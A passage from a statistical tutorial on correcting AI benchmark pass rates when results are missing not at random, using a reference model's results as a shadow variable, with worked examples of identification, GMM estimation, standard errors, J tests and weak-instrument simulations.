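We can occasionally tell from the log that exclusion is false. The missing tasks are a mixture of passes and failures, so under exclusion the reference model's pass rate on them must lie between its 22.2% on failures and its 72.7% on passes. If it had passed only 50 of the 280 missing tasks (17.9%), solving the equations would give a negative w(1) and an impossible reporting probability of about 105% for passes. Exclusion would then have to be wrong, unless sampling error explained the result.

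d'Haultfoeuille proves that the data can reject exclusion only when no valid set of reporting probabilities solves the equations. This makes it a weak test, since a badly wrong Z can easily give probabilities between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues simply describe exclusion as not directly testable. A Z with three values would provide a further check, because three equations in two unknowns usually have no solution if exclusion fails.

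### Scores with more than two levels

The equations for the invented log have a single solution because the reported counts in the two columns are not proportional. Suppose instead that the reference model had passed 40% of the tasks in every row of the table. The equations would be

198 × w(1) + 90 × w(0) = 112

297 × w(1) + 135 × w(0) = 168

The bottom equation is the top one multiplied by 1.5, so the analyst would have only one equation in two unknowns and would have to return to the worst-case bounds.

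Completeness rules this out. When Y and Z take finitely many values, completeness requires the matrix of P(R=1, Y=y, Z=z), with a row for each value of Z and a column for each outcome, to have as many linearly independent rows as there are outcomes. Beppu and Morikawa prove that when both Y and Z are categorical and exclusion holds, completeness is necessary as well as sufficient for identification. For a pass-or-fail outcome and a two-valued Z, completeness holds exactly when Y and Z are correlated, so relevance is enough.

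A five-level score has five unknown ratios, but a two-valued Z still supplies only two equations, however strongly it predicts the score. Three levels are enough to see what goes wrong. Suppose that some of the failures in the invented log had earned half marks:

| Reported score | Reference model passed | Reference model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks | 360 | 135 |
| Half marks | 30 | 75 |
| Zero | 20 | 100 |

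The number of missing tasks in each column is unchanged. If 90% of full marks and 50% of the other scores are reported, the true average score is 65.5%. But many other combinations of reporting probabilities also solve the two equations, giving average scores from 62.5% to 69.9%, so Z cannot produce a single answer. It still narrows the range, since the worst-case bounds without it are 54.8% and 82.8%.

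The obvious remedy is a Z with more values. Scoring the reference model on the same five-level scale gives five equations. Pass-or-fail results from two reference models give only four combinations, one too few, but three models give eight. The extra values help only if they distinguish between the evaluated model's scores. If Z combines results from several models, exclusion must hold for those results jointly.

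Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data*, show that the average score can sometimes be identified even when the reporting probabilities cannot. It is enough that the analyst can assign a number to each value of Z so that, among reported tasks with any given score, the numbers average out to that score. With a two-valued Z and three equally spaced scores, this requires the reference model's pass rate on half-mark tasks to be exactly midway between its rates on zero-mark and full-mark tasks. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the pass rate on half-mark tasks is 29% and the midpoint between the other two rates, 17% and 73%, is 45%.

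### Continuous outcomes

Some evaluations have outcomes on a continuous scale, such as the error in a numerical forecast. The unknown w is then a whole curve rather than a short list of numbers, and the identifying equation becomes

E[w(Y) | R=1, Z=z] = P(R=0 | Z=z) / P(R=1 | Z=z)

For each value of Z, the average of w over the reported results must equal the odds that a result is missing. Completeness here means that no function of Y except the zero function averages to zero among the reported results at every value of Z.

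A two-valued Z fails this condition even in simple cases. In an example from Beppu and Morikawa, simplified here by omitting the covariate, the reported outcomes are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is 0 when Z = 0 and 1 when Z = 1. The function 1 + Y − Y² averages to zero in both groups. Subtracting a small multiple of it from w therefore gives a second curve that satisfies both equations and fits the data equally well.

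A continuous Z can satisfy completeness, but d'Haultfoeuille points out that the problem is then ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the estimated distributions can produce large errors in the solution. His estimator addresses this with a penalty that keeps the estimated curve from swinging too widely. He also notes that no statistical test of completeness existed for continuous outcomes. His 2010 paper in the *Journal of Econometrics* proves that exclusion, completeness and a positive reporting probability for every outcome together identify the full distribution of Y, Z and R. The result covers both discrete and continuous outcomes and requires no assumption about the shape of the reporting probability.

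### Assuming a shape for the reporting probability

When completeness fails or is too hard to establish, an analyst can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming how reporting varies with the outcome. Beppu and Morikawa assume that the reporting probability rises or falls steadily with the outcome along a curve of known form, such as a logistic curve, so the analyst estimates only the curve's coefficients.

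Besides exclusion, they mainly require that, for every value of the covariates, two values of Z give different distributions of reported outcomes, and that the ratio of those distributions rise or fall steadily with the outcome. The analyst must also be able to identify a model of the reported outcomes, and the set of possible outcomes must not depend on Z or the covariates. Finally, a certain integral must be finite, which it always is when there are finitely many possible outcomes.

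The condition on the ratio is attractive because an analyst can check it using the log. In the three-level example, full marks are 2.0 times as common among reported tasks the reference model passed as among those it failed. The ratio is 0.30 for half marks and 0.15 for zero. The ratio rises with the score, so a two-valued Z is now enough.

But the shape of the curve is still an assumption. In the three-level example, fitting a logistic curve in the score gives exactly one solution, with an average score of 63.8% instead of the true 65.5%. The fitted reporting probabilities for zero, half and full marks are 42%, 70% and 88%, whereas the real ones are 50%, 50% and 90%. The wrong curve solves both equations exactly, so the analyst can't detect the error from the fit. The weaker assumptions gave a range that contained the true average, but the logistic curve gives a single number that is slightly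 wrong.

### The odds ratio

Miao and colleagues give a more general condition for identification, which covers models with and without an assumed curve. They work with the log odds ratio

OR(y) = log[w(y)/w(0)]

w(y) is the odds that a result with outcome y is missing. OR(y) is the log of the ratio between those odds and the odds for a baseline outcome, here a failure. If results are missing at random, OR(y) is zero for every outcome. In the invented log, OR(1) is log(1/9), or about −2.2. Exclusion ensures that OR(y) depends only on the outcome, not on Z.

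The odds ratio converts the distribution of reported outcomes into the distribution of missing ones. In the invented log, the ratio of reported passes to reported failures is 495 to 225. Multiplying the passes by 1/9 gives 55 to 225, which is the ratio among the missing tasks.

Identification fails if two different models of the missing results can produce the same observed data. Let P₁ and OR₁ be the outcome distribution and log odds ratio in one candidate model, and P₂ and OR₂ those in another. Miao and colleagues prove that, given a valid shadow variable, the full distribution is identified if and only if no two different candidates satisfy

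P₁(y | z, R=0) / P₂(y | z, R=0) = C × exp(OR₁(y)) / exp(OR₂(y))

for all y and z, where C is a constant that depends on the two odds ratios. The right-hand side does not involve z. If the left-hand side changes with z for every pair of different candidates, they can never match, and only one model can fit the data. The average of exp(OR(Y)) over the reported results must also be finite.

Pass-or-fail outcomes with a two-valued Z meet the condition. So do many models in which Z is continuous and the outcome equals a function of Z plus a random error, which may be normally distributed. These models need no assumption about the shape of the reporting probability. A three-level score with a two-valued Z and no further restrictions does not meet the condition, consistent with the rank calculation.

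The Connecticut data show how much a correction of this kind can change. Cheng and colleagues used the father's absence as the shadow variable and assumed a logistic reporting probability. They estimated that the odds of a teacher's report being missing were about 8.6 times as high if the teacher would have reported psychopathology. For children with a father figure at home and no health problems, the rate of psychopathology in their model is 15% when the teacher reported. Multiplying the odds of psychopathology by 8.6 gives a rate of about 60% when the teacher did not report.

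*Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026) suggests the opposite, that teachers may be more likely to complete the form when a child appears abnormal. The estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence against that suggestion. Its p-value is just below 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.02 to 73, which corresponds to a rate of 15% to 93% among children with no report.

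## How does GMM produce an estimate and its error?

A real log may give more equations than unknowns, and sampling error usually keeps them from all holding at once. GMM finds the parameter values that come closest to satisfying all the equations and also gives a standard error for the pass rate.

### Setting averages to zero

A moment condition is an equation in which an expectation equals zero at the true parameter values. For example, the pass rate μ of a fully reported evaluation satisfies E[Y − μ] = 0. Replacing the expectation with the average over the tasks in the log and solving for μ gives the share of tasks passed. This is the method of moments, which needs as many conditions as unknowns.

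With more conditions than unknowns, usually no value satisfies them all. Suppose two independent samples of tasks from the same source give pass rates of 54%, with a standard error of 1 point, and 58%, with a standard error of 2 points. A single μ can't equal both. GMM, which the economist Lars Peter Hansen introduced in 1982, divides each squared miss by its variance and picks the value that makes the total smallest:

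(54 − μ)²/1² + (58 − μ)²/2²

The minimum is at μ = 54.8, closer to the more precise sample. The total there is 3.2, which measures how much the two samples disagree.

In general, let ḡ(θ) be the list of sample averages at parameter values θ. GMM minimises

Q(θ) = ḡ(θ)ᵀ W ḡ(θ)

where the weighting matrix W determines how much each miss counts.

### The estimator of Wang, Shao and Kim

Wang, Shao and Kim (2014), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach for Identification and Estimation with Nonignorable Nonresponse*, applied GMM to data with a shadow variable. They assume a formula for the reporting probability but leave the distribution of the outcome and covariates unrestricted. A common formula is

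π(Y, X) = expit(g0 + gX·X + gY·Y)

where expit(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. The coefficient gY is zero if results are missing at random given X, and positive if passes are more likely to be reported than failures of the same kind. Z does not appear in the formula, because of exclusion.

The moment conditions are

E[(R/π(Y, X) − 1) × h(Z, X)] = 0

E[RY/π(Y, X) − μ] = 0

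where h(Z, X) is a list of functions that the analyst chooses, usually 1, X and Z.

The top condition holds because of exclusion. Among tasks with the same Y, X and Z, the share with a reported result is π(Y, X), so R/π averages 1 and R/π − 1 averages 0. The average is still 0 after multiplying R/π − 1 by a function of Z and X. If each reported task is weighted by 1/π, the reported tasks should therefore match the full task list in number, in their mix of subjects and in how many of them the reference model passed. The calculation never uses the unseen outcomes, because R/π is 0 when R = 0, whatever Y is.

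In the 2015 slides *Welcome to the world of non-ignorable nonresponse*, Kim, one of the method's three inventors, traces equations of this type to Kott and Chang's 2010 work on survey weights. The 2014 paper supplied the theory by proving that the estimates converge on the true values as the data grow and that their errors are approximately normal in large samples.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. With p columns of covariates, the reporting probability has p + 2 unknown coefficients. Each entry of h gives one equation, so 1, X and a single-column Z give p + 2 equations, exactly enough. The condition for the pass rate adds one more equation and one more unknown, μ. Without Z, the analyst is one equation short, and Bücker shows that a curve of parameter values satisfies the remaining equations. Having as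 many equations as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient, because an irrelevant Z adds an equation that carries no information.

### Solving the invented log

The example has no covariates, so h is just 1 and Z. Multiplied by 1,000, the three conditions are

495/π(1) + 225/π(0) = 1,000

360/π(1) + 50/π(0) = 500

495/π(1) = 1,000 × μ

Suppose the software starts with a reporting probability of π = 0.72 for both passes and failures (g0 = 0.944 and gY = 0). The top equation holds, because 720/0.72 is 1,000. The middle one fails, because the reference model passed 410/0.72, or about 569, tasks in the weighted log but 500 in the full list. Raising gY and lowering g0 shifts weight from reported passes to reported failures, which the reference model passed less often. Both equations hold at g0 = 0 and gY = 2.197. The reporting probability is then expit(0), or 50%, for failures and expit(2.197),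 or 90%, for passes, and the last equation gives μ = 55%.

With a pass-or-fail outcome and no covariates, the logistic formula doesn't restrict the two reporting probabilities, because its two coefficients can produce any pair of values. If X includes the task's subject, the formula requires the odds of being reported to be higher for a pass than for a failure by the same factor in every subject. In the example, that factor is e^2.197, or 9.

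Small samples may have no solution at all. Kim gives an example with ten units, a two-valued covariate and a two-valued shadow variable. For one value of the covariate, the equations are

1/π(1) + 1/π(0) = 2

1/π(1) + 2/π(0) = 4

They require 1/π(0) = 2 and 1/π(1) = 0, but the second is impossible because one divided by a probability is at least 1. A likelihood-based method applied to the same ten rows still gives estimates, with reporting probabilities of 100% and 75% for this group. Fitting a separate model to each subject could lead to the same problem in subjects with few tasks.

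### The standard error

The influence function gives a number for each task. Adding one more task of the same kind to the log would change the estimated pass rate by roughly that number divided by the number of tasks. For this estimator it is

ψ = RY/π − μ − q(Z) × (R/π − 1)

If the analyst knew the reporting probabilities, ψ would be just RY/π − μ. The last term accounts for having to estimate them from the same log. The function q(Z) has to make small errors in the reporting probabilities cancel out, which means that it must average 1 over the reported passes and 0 over the reported failures:

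360 × q(1) + 135 × q(0) = 495

50 × q(1) + 175 × q(0) = 0

The solution is q(1) = 1.54 and q(0) = −0.44. The log has only six kinds of task, so the whole calculation fits in a table.

| Evaluated model | Reference model | Tasks | Influence ψ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported pass | Passed | 360 | 0.39 | 9% |
| Reported pass | Failed | 135 | 0.61 | 8% |
| Reported failure | Passed | 50 | −2.09 | 36% |
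| Reported failure | Failed | 175 | −0.11 | 0.4% |
| Missing | Passed | 90 | 0.99 | 15% |
| Missing | Failed | 190 | −0.99 | 31% |

The influences add up to zero, and the average of their squares is 0.59994. The standard error is therefore √(0.59994/1,000) = 0.02449, or about 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 50.2% to 59.8% and does not overlap the interval of 65.4% to 72.1% around the uncorrected 68.75%.

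If all 1,000 outcomes were known, the standard error would be √(0.55 × 0.45/1,000), or 1.6 points. The log has 720 results but gives about as precise an estimate as 410 tasks with no missing results. The 50 tasks that the evaluated model failed and the reference model passed are 5% of the total but account for 36% of the variance, because they largely determine what mix of reference-model results to expect among the missing failures. One more task of this kind would lower the estimate by 0.2 points.

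Both standard errors treat the 1,000 tasks as a random sample from a larger population. Some analysts care only about these tasks, and for them only the missing results create uncertainty. The variance of 0.59994 splits into 0.2475 from sampling tasks and 0.3524 from the missing results. Keeping only the second part gives a standard error of 1.9 points.

The same method gives a standard error of 0.46 for gY and a 95% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. If exclusion holds, the log is strong evidence that the missingness is nonignorable.

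### More equations than unknowns

Suppose the analyst can divide the reference model's 500 failures into near misses and clear failures. Z now has three values, so there are three equations for the two reporting probabilities. The counts below include some sampling error.

| | Reference model passed | Near miss | Clear failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported passes | 360 | 81 | 54 |
| Reported failures | 50 | 55 | 120 |
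| Missing results | 90 | 74 | 116 |
| Total | 500 | 210 | 290 |

With the true reporting probabilities of 90% and 50%, the weighted totals are 500, 200 and 300. The total is off by 10 tasks in two of the columns, and no other pair of probabilities fits all three columns.

GMM usually deals with this in two steps. The first step gives every squared miss the same weight and yields reporting probabilities of 89.0% and 51.3% and a pass rate of 55.6%. The analyst uses these probabilities to estimate the variance of each column's miss. A reported task adds (1/π − 1)² to the variance and a missing task adds 1, so the variances are about 141, 125 and 225. The second step divides each squared miss by its variance and minimises again. The reporting probabilities become 89.3% and 50.6%, and the pass rate becomes 55.4%. The change is small here because the variances are similar.

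In matrix form, W in step two is the inverse of the moments' estimated covariance matrix. Kim gives the resulting variance of the estimates as

V(θ̂) ≈ (Γᵀ Σ⁻¹ Γ)⁻¹

Here Γ is the matrix of derivatives of the summed moments with respect to the parameters, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those sums. Estimates are precise when the moments move quickly away from zero as the parameters move away from their true values (a large Γ) and when the moments contain little noise (a small Σ). For the original two-column log, the formula gives 2.4 points, the same as the influence function.

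When the covariates and shadow variables are continuous, the analyst can add any number of equations, for instance by using squares and products of X and Z. Ai, Linton and Zhang (2018), in *A Simple and Efficient Estimation Method for Models with Nonignorable Missing Data*, show that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, however many equations the analyst chooses. If the number of equations grows at a suitable rate with the sample, the variance falls to the lowest level possible under the model's assumptions. Standard GMM software can do the computation, but Liu, Li and Qin (2019), in *Full-semiparametric-likelihood-based inference for non-ignorable missing data*, warn that the computation may fail to converge when some of the equations are highly correlated.

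### The J test and its limits

Extra equations also make it possible to test whether all the moment conditions are true. The test uses the J statistic, which is the minimised total of squared misses divided by their variances. If the conditions are all true, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra equations. With one extra equation, J would then exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

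In the three-column log, J is 1.2, so the moment conditions' deviations from zero look like ordinary sampling error. If 84 results had been missing among the near misses and 106 among the clear failures, J would have been 4.7, and the test would have rejected the model. The rejection would not identify the cause, which, with covariates in the model, could be a failure of the exclusion assumption or a wrong formula for the reporting probability.

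The original two-column log has no spare equation, so J is zero whether or not the assumptions hold. Even with spare equations, J only tests whether some set of reporting probabilities fits the log. If 64 near misses and 126 clear failures had missing results, probabilities of 90% and 50% would fit all three columns perfectly, giving a J of zero and an estimate of 55%. But the same log could come from a developer that left out tasks based on the reference model's results rather than its own model's. The true pass rate would then be 65.1%, so the estimate would be about 10 points too low even though J was zero.

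Adding a second reference model doesn't solve this problem. If a developer leaves out tasks that many models fail, the exclusion assumption can fail in the same direction for both reference models, and their estimates may agree and still be wrong. Kim closes by mentioning the shortage of tools for checking models of this kind.

### Tests on Korean incomes

Wang, Shao and Kim tested their estimator in simulations and on the Korean Labor and Income Panel Survey. The survey has since become a regular test case, and *Boosting prediction with data missing not at random* (2025) lists six other papers that analyse it. Researchers use it partly because a version covering 2,506 wage earners includes everyone's 2008 income. They can delete some of the incomes by a rule they choose and compare a method's estimate with the true mean.

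*Semiparametric response model with nonignorable nonresponse* (2018) did this with two deletion rules. Under both, among people with the same income the year before, higher earners were less likely to report. Neither rule used gender, age or education, so the exclusion condition held by design, and these three served as the shadow variables for a GMM estimator. The true mean income was 1.85 million won. GMM gave 1.80 million under the first rule, with a 95% interval of 1.68 to 1.92 million, and 1.77 million under the second. Two other estimators came within 0.01 million of the true mean under both rules, and their intervals under the first rule were 50 to 60% as wide as GMM's.

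These results modestly support GMM. Its interval under the first rule contains the true mean, but both estimates are too low. With one data set per rule, it is hard to tell whether the errors come from bias or chance. The shadow variables were probably also weak, because gender, age and education may add little to a prediction that already uses the previous year's income.

Incomes are also harder to fit than the invented log, because the logistic curve for the reporting probability can have the wrong shape. *Semiparametric Optimal Estimation With Nonignorable Nonresponse Data* (2016) applied eight deletion rules to the same survey. Under one of them, the reporting probability is 50% for incomes up to 1.7 million won and 90% above that, and a logistic curve in income can't reproduce the jump. The invented log has the same two rates, but its outcome is pass or fail, so the curve has only two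 points to fit and can match both exactly.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Evaluators often run each task several times. The attempts are not independent, since a model tends to fail a hard task every time and a classifier that reads only the prompt tends to block every attempt. If the reference model ran only once per task, all attempts at a task also have the same Z.

Suppose an evaluator ran each of the 1,000 tasks five times, with the same proportions of results as before. Treating the 5,000 rows as independent gives a standard error of √(0.6/5,000), or 1.1 points. That is too small. The remedy is to cluster the errors by task, which means averaging the influence values within each task before squaring them:

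standard error = √(Σ ψ̄ᵢ²)/1,000

where ψ̄ᵢ is the average influence of the attempts on task i. If the influences of two attempts on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.9 points. If the correlation is 1, it is 2.4 points, and the four extra runs have added nothing.

The covariance matrix in the two-step procedure needs the same treatment. Otherwise the variances are usually too small, J is too large, and the test rejects good models too often. Tasks can also be related, for example as questions about the same passage or bugs from the same code repository. The clusters should then be the passages or repositories, but clustered standard errors are unreliable with only a handful of clusters.

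### Other estimators

*A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (Zhao, 2025) divides most shadow variable methods into two groups. One group, which includes the GMM estimator, assumes a formula for the reporting probability but not for the outcome. The other does the reverse.

The pseudo-likelihood method of Zhao and Shao (2015) is one of the methods that model the outcome. It uses the known distribution of Z over the full task list to fit a model of the outcome given Z that reproduces the reference model's pass rates on the evaluated model's reported passes and reported failures (72.7% and 22.2% in the invented log). The evaluated model's fitted pass rates are 80% on tasks the reference model passed and 30% on those it failed. Each group has 500 tasks, so the overall rate is again 55%. With covariates, the analyst must specify how the chance of passing depends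 on subject, length and the reference model's result. If that formula is wrong, the estimate is generally biased.

Zhao and Ma also estimate the coefficients of an outcome model, and their procedure avoids estimating the reporting probability. To get a pass rate from such a model, the analyst averages its predictions over all tasks.

Some methods relax the formula for the reporting probability instead of dropping it. Shao and Wang's (2016) model allows the covariates to affect reporting in any way, and assumes a form only for how reporting varies with the outcome. Their estimator is slow because it has to re-estimate the unknown effect of the covariates for every trial value of the outcome's coefficient. *Avoid Estimating the Unknown Function in a Semiparametric Nonignorable Propensity Model* (Shetty, Ma and Zhao, 2021) removes this step. It needs only a working guess at the effect of the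 covariates, and the estimates still converge to the true values if the guess is wrong. This suits evaluation logs where a task's length or subject might affect refusals in complicated ways.

Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen's doubly robust estimator, from *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015), combines three models. The first is for the log odds ratio between reporting and the outcome, which is gY in the logistic formula. The second is for the probability that a task with a baseline outcome, such as a failure, is reported. The third is for the joint distribution of Y and Z among reported tasks. The first model must be correct, but only one of the other two has to be. A mistake about how strongly reporting depends on the outcome, which is the hardest thing to check, therefore still biases the estimate.

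The estimator of Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen targets the mean alone and needs no formula for either the reporting probability or the outcome. It replaces each missing outcome with a number δ(Z, X), chosen so that among reported tasks

E[δ(Z, X) | R=1, X, Y] = Y

In the invented log, this is the condition that defined q(Z), so δ is 1.54 if the reference model passed and −0.44 if it failed. These numbers are not probabilities, and a single one says little about its task, but their average over the missing tasks is right. The estimated pass rate is

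(495 + 90 × 1.54 − 190 × 0.44)/1,000 = 55%

The method never divides by a reporting probability, so it doesn't produce very large weights, but it requires that a suitable δ exists. As Bücker describes, the estimator approximates δ with a set of simple functions and adds a penalty to keep the solution stable.

| Method | What must be correct | What can take any form |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Shao and Kim | Reporting probability | Outcome |
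| Shao and Wang; Shetty and colleagues | How reporting varies with the outcome | Outcome; effect of covariates on reporting |
| Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen | Log odds ratio, and one of the two baseline models | Nothing entirely, but one baseline model may be wrong |
| Zhao and Shao; Zhao and Ma | Outcome given X and Z | Reporting probability |
| Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen | Existence of δ | Outcome and reporting probability |

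Another option is to make more modeling assumptions to get a more precise estimate. Liu and colleagues assume a logistic reporting probability and a model of the outcomes among reported cases, which an analyst can check against the log. If both are right, their estimates have the smallest variance possible under those assumptions. Their method can sometimes work without a shadow variable, depending on the form of the outcome model. In their example with a normal outcome model, it fails without one if the mean is a linear function of the covariates and the variance is constant.

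For a pass-or-fail benchmark with a few broad subjects, the choice between the methods in the table matters little, because the analyst can give each subject its own reporting probabilities for passes and failures, without assuming a formula that could have the wrong shape. The choice matters more with continuous scores, or with many covariates and few tasks for each combination of their values. All the methods in the table assume exclusion, so agreement between their pass rates is not evidence that the shadow variable is valid.

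## What if the shadow variable is weak or failures are rarely reported?

A shadow variable can satisfy exclusion and still give an estimate of the pass rate that is too imprecise to use. This happens if the variable barely predicts the outcome or if almost no failures are reported.

### A reference model that barely predicts the outcome

In the invented log, the evaluated model passes 80% of the tasks the reference model passed and 30% of the rest. If these figures were 60% and 50% instead, only the split between the columns would change. The true pass rate would still be 55%, and 90% of passes and 50% of failures would still have a reported result.

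| | Reference model passed | Reference model failed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported passes | 270 | 225 | 495 |
| Reported failures | 100 | 125 | 225 |
| Missing results | 130 | 150 | 280 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The identifying equations become

270 × w(1) + 100 × w(0) = 130

225 × w(1) + 125 × w(0) = 150

The solution is again w(1) = 1/9 and w(0) = 1, so Z still identifies the pass rate as 55%. But the standard error rises from 2.4 to 11.2 points.

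The reference model now passed 54.5% of the reported passes, 44.4% of the reported failures and 46.4% of the missing tasks. The estimate depends on where 46.4% falls between the other two rates, which were 50 points apart in the original log and are now 10 apart. If the reference model had passed five more of the missing tasks, the estimate would rise from 55% to 60%, compared with a rise of 1 point in the original log. Chance alone typically changes the number of missing tasks it passes by about eight.

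The 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 77%. The worst-case bounds, which don't use the reference model, are 49.5% and 77.5%, so the shadow variable has added almost nothing. Getting the standard error back to 2.4 points would take about 21,000 tasks.

In about a third of logs of this size, there would also be no estimate, because the reference model would by chance pass a smaller share of the missing tasks than of the reported failures. The equations then give a negative w(1), which is impossible, and software that uses the logistic formula keeps raising gY without reaching a solution, because none exists. With the original reference model, this would happen in fewer than 1% of logs.

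Chen and colleagues use "weak shadow variable" differently, to mean a variable that need not satisfy completeness. Here completeness holds, and a long enough log would let us estimate the 55% precisely.

### When only one failure in twenty is reported

With the original reference model, suppose that only 5% of failures are reported. The log then contains on average 22.5 of the 450 failures, including 5 that the reference model passed. The reported pass rate is 95.7%, and the worst-case bounds are 49.5% and 97.8%.

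Each reported failure represents 20 failures, and the standard error is 7.8 points. The five tasks that the evaluated model failed and the reference model passed account for 73% of the variance. If the log included six such tasks instead of five, the estimate would fall from 55% to 52%, and with seven, the equations would have no valid solution.

The correction is still useful here because its 95% interval, about 40% to 70%, excludes the reported 95.7% and much of the range between the worst-case bounds. A better shadow variable would make the estimate much more precise. If the reference model passed 90% of the tasks the evaluated model passes and 10% of those it fails, the standard error would be about 3.8 points, though that figure is rough because so few failures are reported.

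### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how much information a set of weights throws away is the effective sample size, which Bücker takes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

ESS = (Σωᵢ)² / Σωᵢ²

where ωᵢ is 1/π for a task with a reported result and 0 for a missing one. It is roughly the number of equally weighted results that would give a weighted average the same precision. In the original log, 495 passes have a weight of 1.11 and 225 failures have a weight of 2, so the effective sample size is 662. It can never exceed the number of reported results (720 here), and equals it only when all the weights are the same.

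When only 5% of failures have a reported result, the effective sample size is 104, but in the log with the weak reference model it is still 662, because the weights depend on the evaluated model's outcomes and not on Z. Bücker proves this in general. An analyst who checked only the effective sample size would miss the problem in the log with the weak reference model, where the estimate has an 11-point standard error.

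Estimation can fail because the effective sample size is too small, even when identification is strong. Bücker simulated 12,000 data sets for empirical likelihood, a relative of GMM that reweights the reported results until the sample moments are exactly zero, which is sometimes impossible. Doubling the effective sample size multiplied the odds of finding suitable weights by 3.8, while a tenfold increase in the strength of identification multiplied them by only 1.02.

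### Why a pass-or-fail outcome limits the damage

With only two outcomes, the weights can only become so uneven. The most extreme assumption about the original log is that all 280 missing tasks would fail. Each reported failure then stands for 2.2 tasks, and the effective sample size is 614, the lowest possible under any assumption about reporting that fits the log. If all 280 would pass, it is 695. In the log with 5% of failures reported, the minimum is about 85, so the limit is reassuring only when the log contains a decent number of failures.

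Under the logistic formula, the weight is 1 plus an exponential function of the outcome, so if a continuous outcome has no lower bound, one extreme result can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. In Bücker's example, the outcome is normally distributed and 60% of its values are missing. With 1,000 observations, the effective sample size is about 220 if the analyst assumes that gY is −1, and about 3 if the assumed value is −2.

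Restricting scores to a fixed range doesn't by itself prevent this. Bücker shows that when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the effective sample size falls much more slowly but still has no floor. A floor requires a definite share of the results to sit exactly at the end of the scale that receives the largest weights. A partial-credit benchmark on which many tasks score exactly zero would meet that condition if low scores are the ones that go missing.

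Estimates for continuous outcomes can be unreliable even in large samples with a strong shadow variable. Li, Qin and Liu (2025), in *Instability of inverse probability weighting methods*, simulated data sets of 20,000 observations with about a third of the outcomes missing. The shadow variable had a correlation of about 0.7 with the part of the outcome that the covariate didn't explain. The true coefficient on the outcome was 3, but the estimates averaged 4.16 across 1,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 7.08. One of the equations had two solutions for this coefficient even with the other coefficients fixed at their true values. They attribute the instability to estimating the average of an exponential function, which a few extreme outcomes can dominate, and propose modeling the reported outcomes as well. For a pass-or-fail outcome without covariates, the equations for w(1) and w(0)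 are linear, so they have exactly one solution if the shadow variable is at all relevant, though that solution may not be valid.

### Bücker's simulations

Most papers on shadow variables treat relevance as a condition that either holds or fails. Bücker credits Nakano and Hoshino (2026) with the observation that it can hold but be weak. They studied the estimation of a mean in a linear model. Bücker extends the idea to the GMM conditions by writing the shadow variable as

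Z = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × ν

where S is the part of the outcome's random variation that Z tracks, and ν is noise unrelated to the outcome, the covariates or reporting. Both have a variance of 1. The relevance parameter ρ is the correlation between Z and S, so Z is useless at 0 and tracks S perfectly at 1. The nearest equivalent in the invented logs is the correlation between Z and Y, which is about 0.50 in the original and 0.10 in the version with the weak reference model.

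For each candidate value of gY, the other coefficients can adjust so that every moment condition except the one involving Z holds. The expected value of that last condition is ρ × φ(gY), where φ does not depend on the relevance ρ. Halving ρ therefore halves the distance of this expected value from zero at a wrong candidate. Because sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks, offsetting this takes about four times as many tasks.

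Bücker tested GMM with five values of ρ and three sample sizes, using 500 simulated data sets for each combination. The outcome was continuous, and GMM started its search from ten random points. The table gives the median absolute error of the GMM estimate.

| Relevance ρ | n = 500 | n = 2,000 | n = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.423 | 0.362 | 0.276 |
| 0.10 | 0.339 | 0.240 | 0.117 |
| 0.20 | 0.231 | 0.132 | 0.066 |
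| 0.35 | 0.146 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| 0.50 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.026 |

Dropping the missing cases gave an error of about 0.50 in every cell, regardless of sample size. GMM did better in every cell, but with the weakest shadow variable and 500 observations it removed only about 15% of the error. A more relevant shadow variable can make up for a smaller sample. The error was 0.276 with ρ = 0.05 and 8,000 observations, 0.240 with ρ = 0.10 and 2,000, and 0.231 with ρ = 0.20 and 500. The product ρ√n is about 4.5 in all three cases.

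GMM failed to converge in 24.8% of the data sets in the weakest cell. The failure rate fell as either relevance or the sample size rose, and reached zero for ρ of 0.35 or more with 8,000 observations. Bücker points out that the failed runs are missing not at random, so a summary that drops them without saying so is biased. This makes it hard to know how much to trust GMM's small advantage in the weakest cell.

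The method of Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, which replaces missing outcomes instead of dividing by reporting probabilities, also performed poorly when Z was weak. Without its stabilising penalty, its error in the weakest cell was 0.733, worse than dropping the missing cases. With a suitable penalty, its error was lower than that of dropping them in all 15 cells. For ρ of 0.20 or more, the choice between this method and GMM made little difference. With a weaker Z, GMM tends to fail visibly, by not converging or by producing enormous weights, while Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen's method returns an ordinary-looking number that may be far off.

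### Wald intervals and Anderson–Rubin sets

The usual confidence interval, called a Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed around the truth. This is a poor approximation when the shadow variable is weak, because the estimator divides by the gap between the reference model's pass rates on reported passes and reported failures. In the weak log, that gap is 10 points, with a standard error of 4. If the gap happens to be small in a sample, the estimate can be far from the truth.

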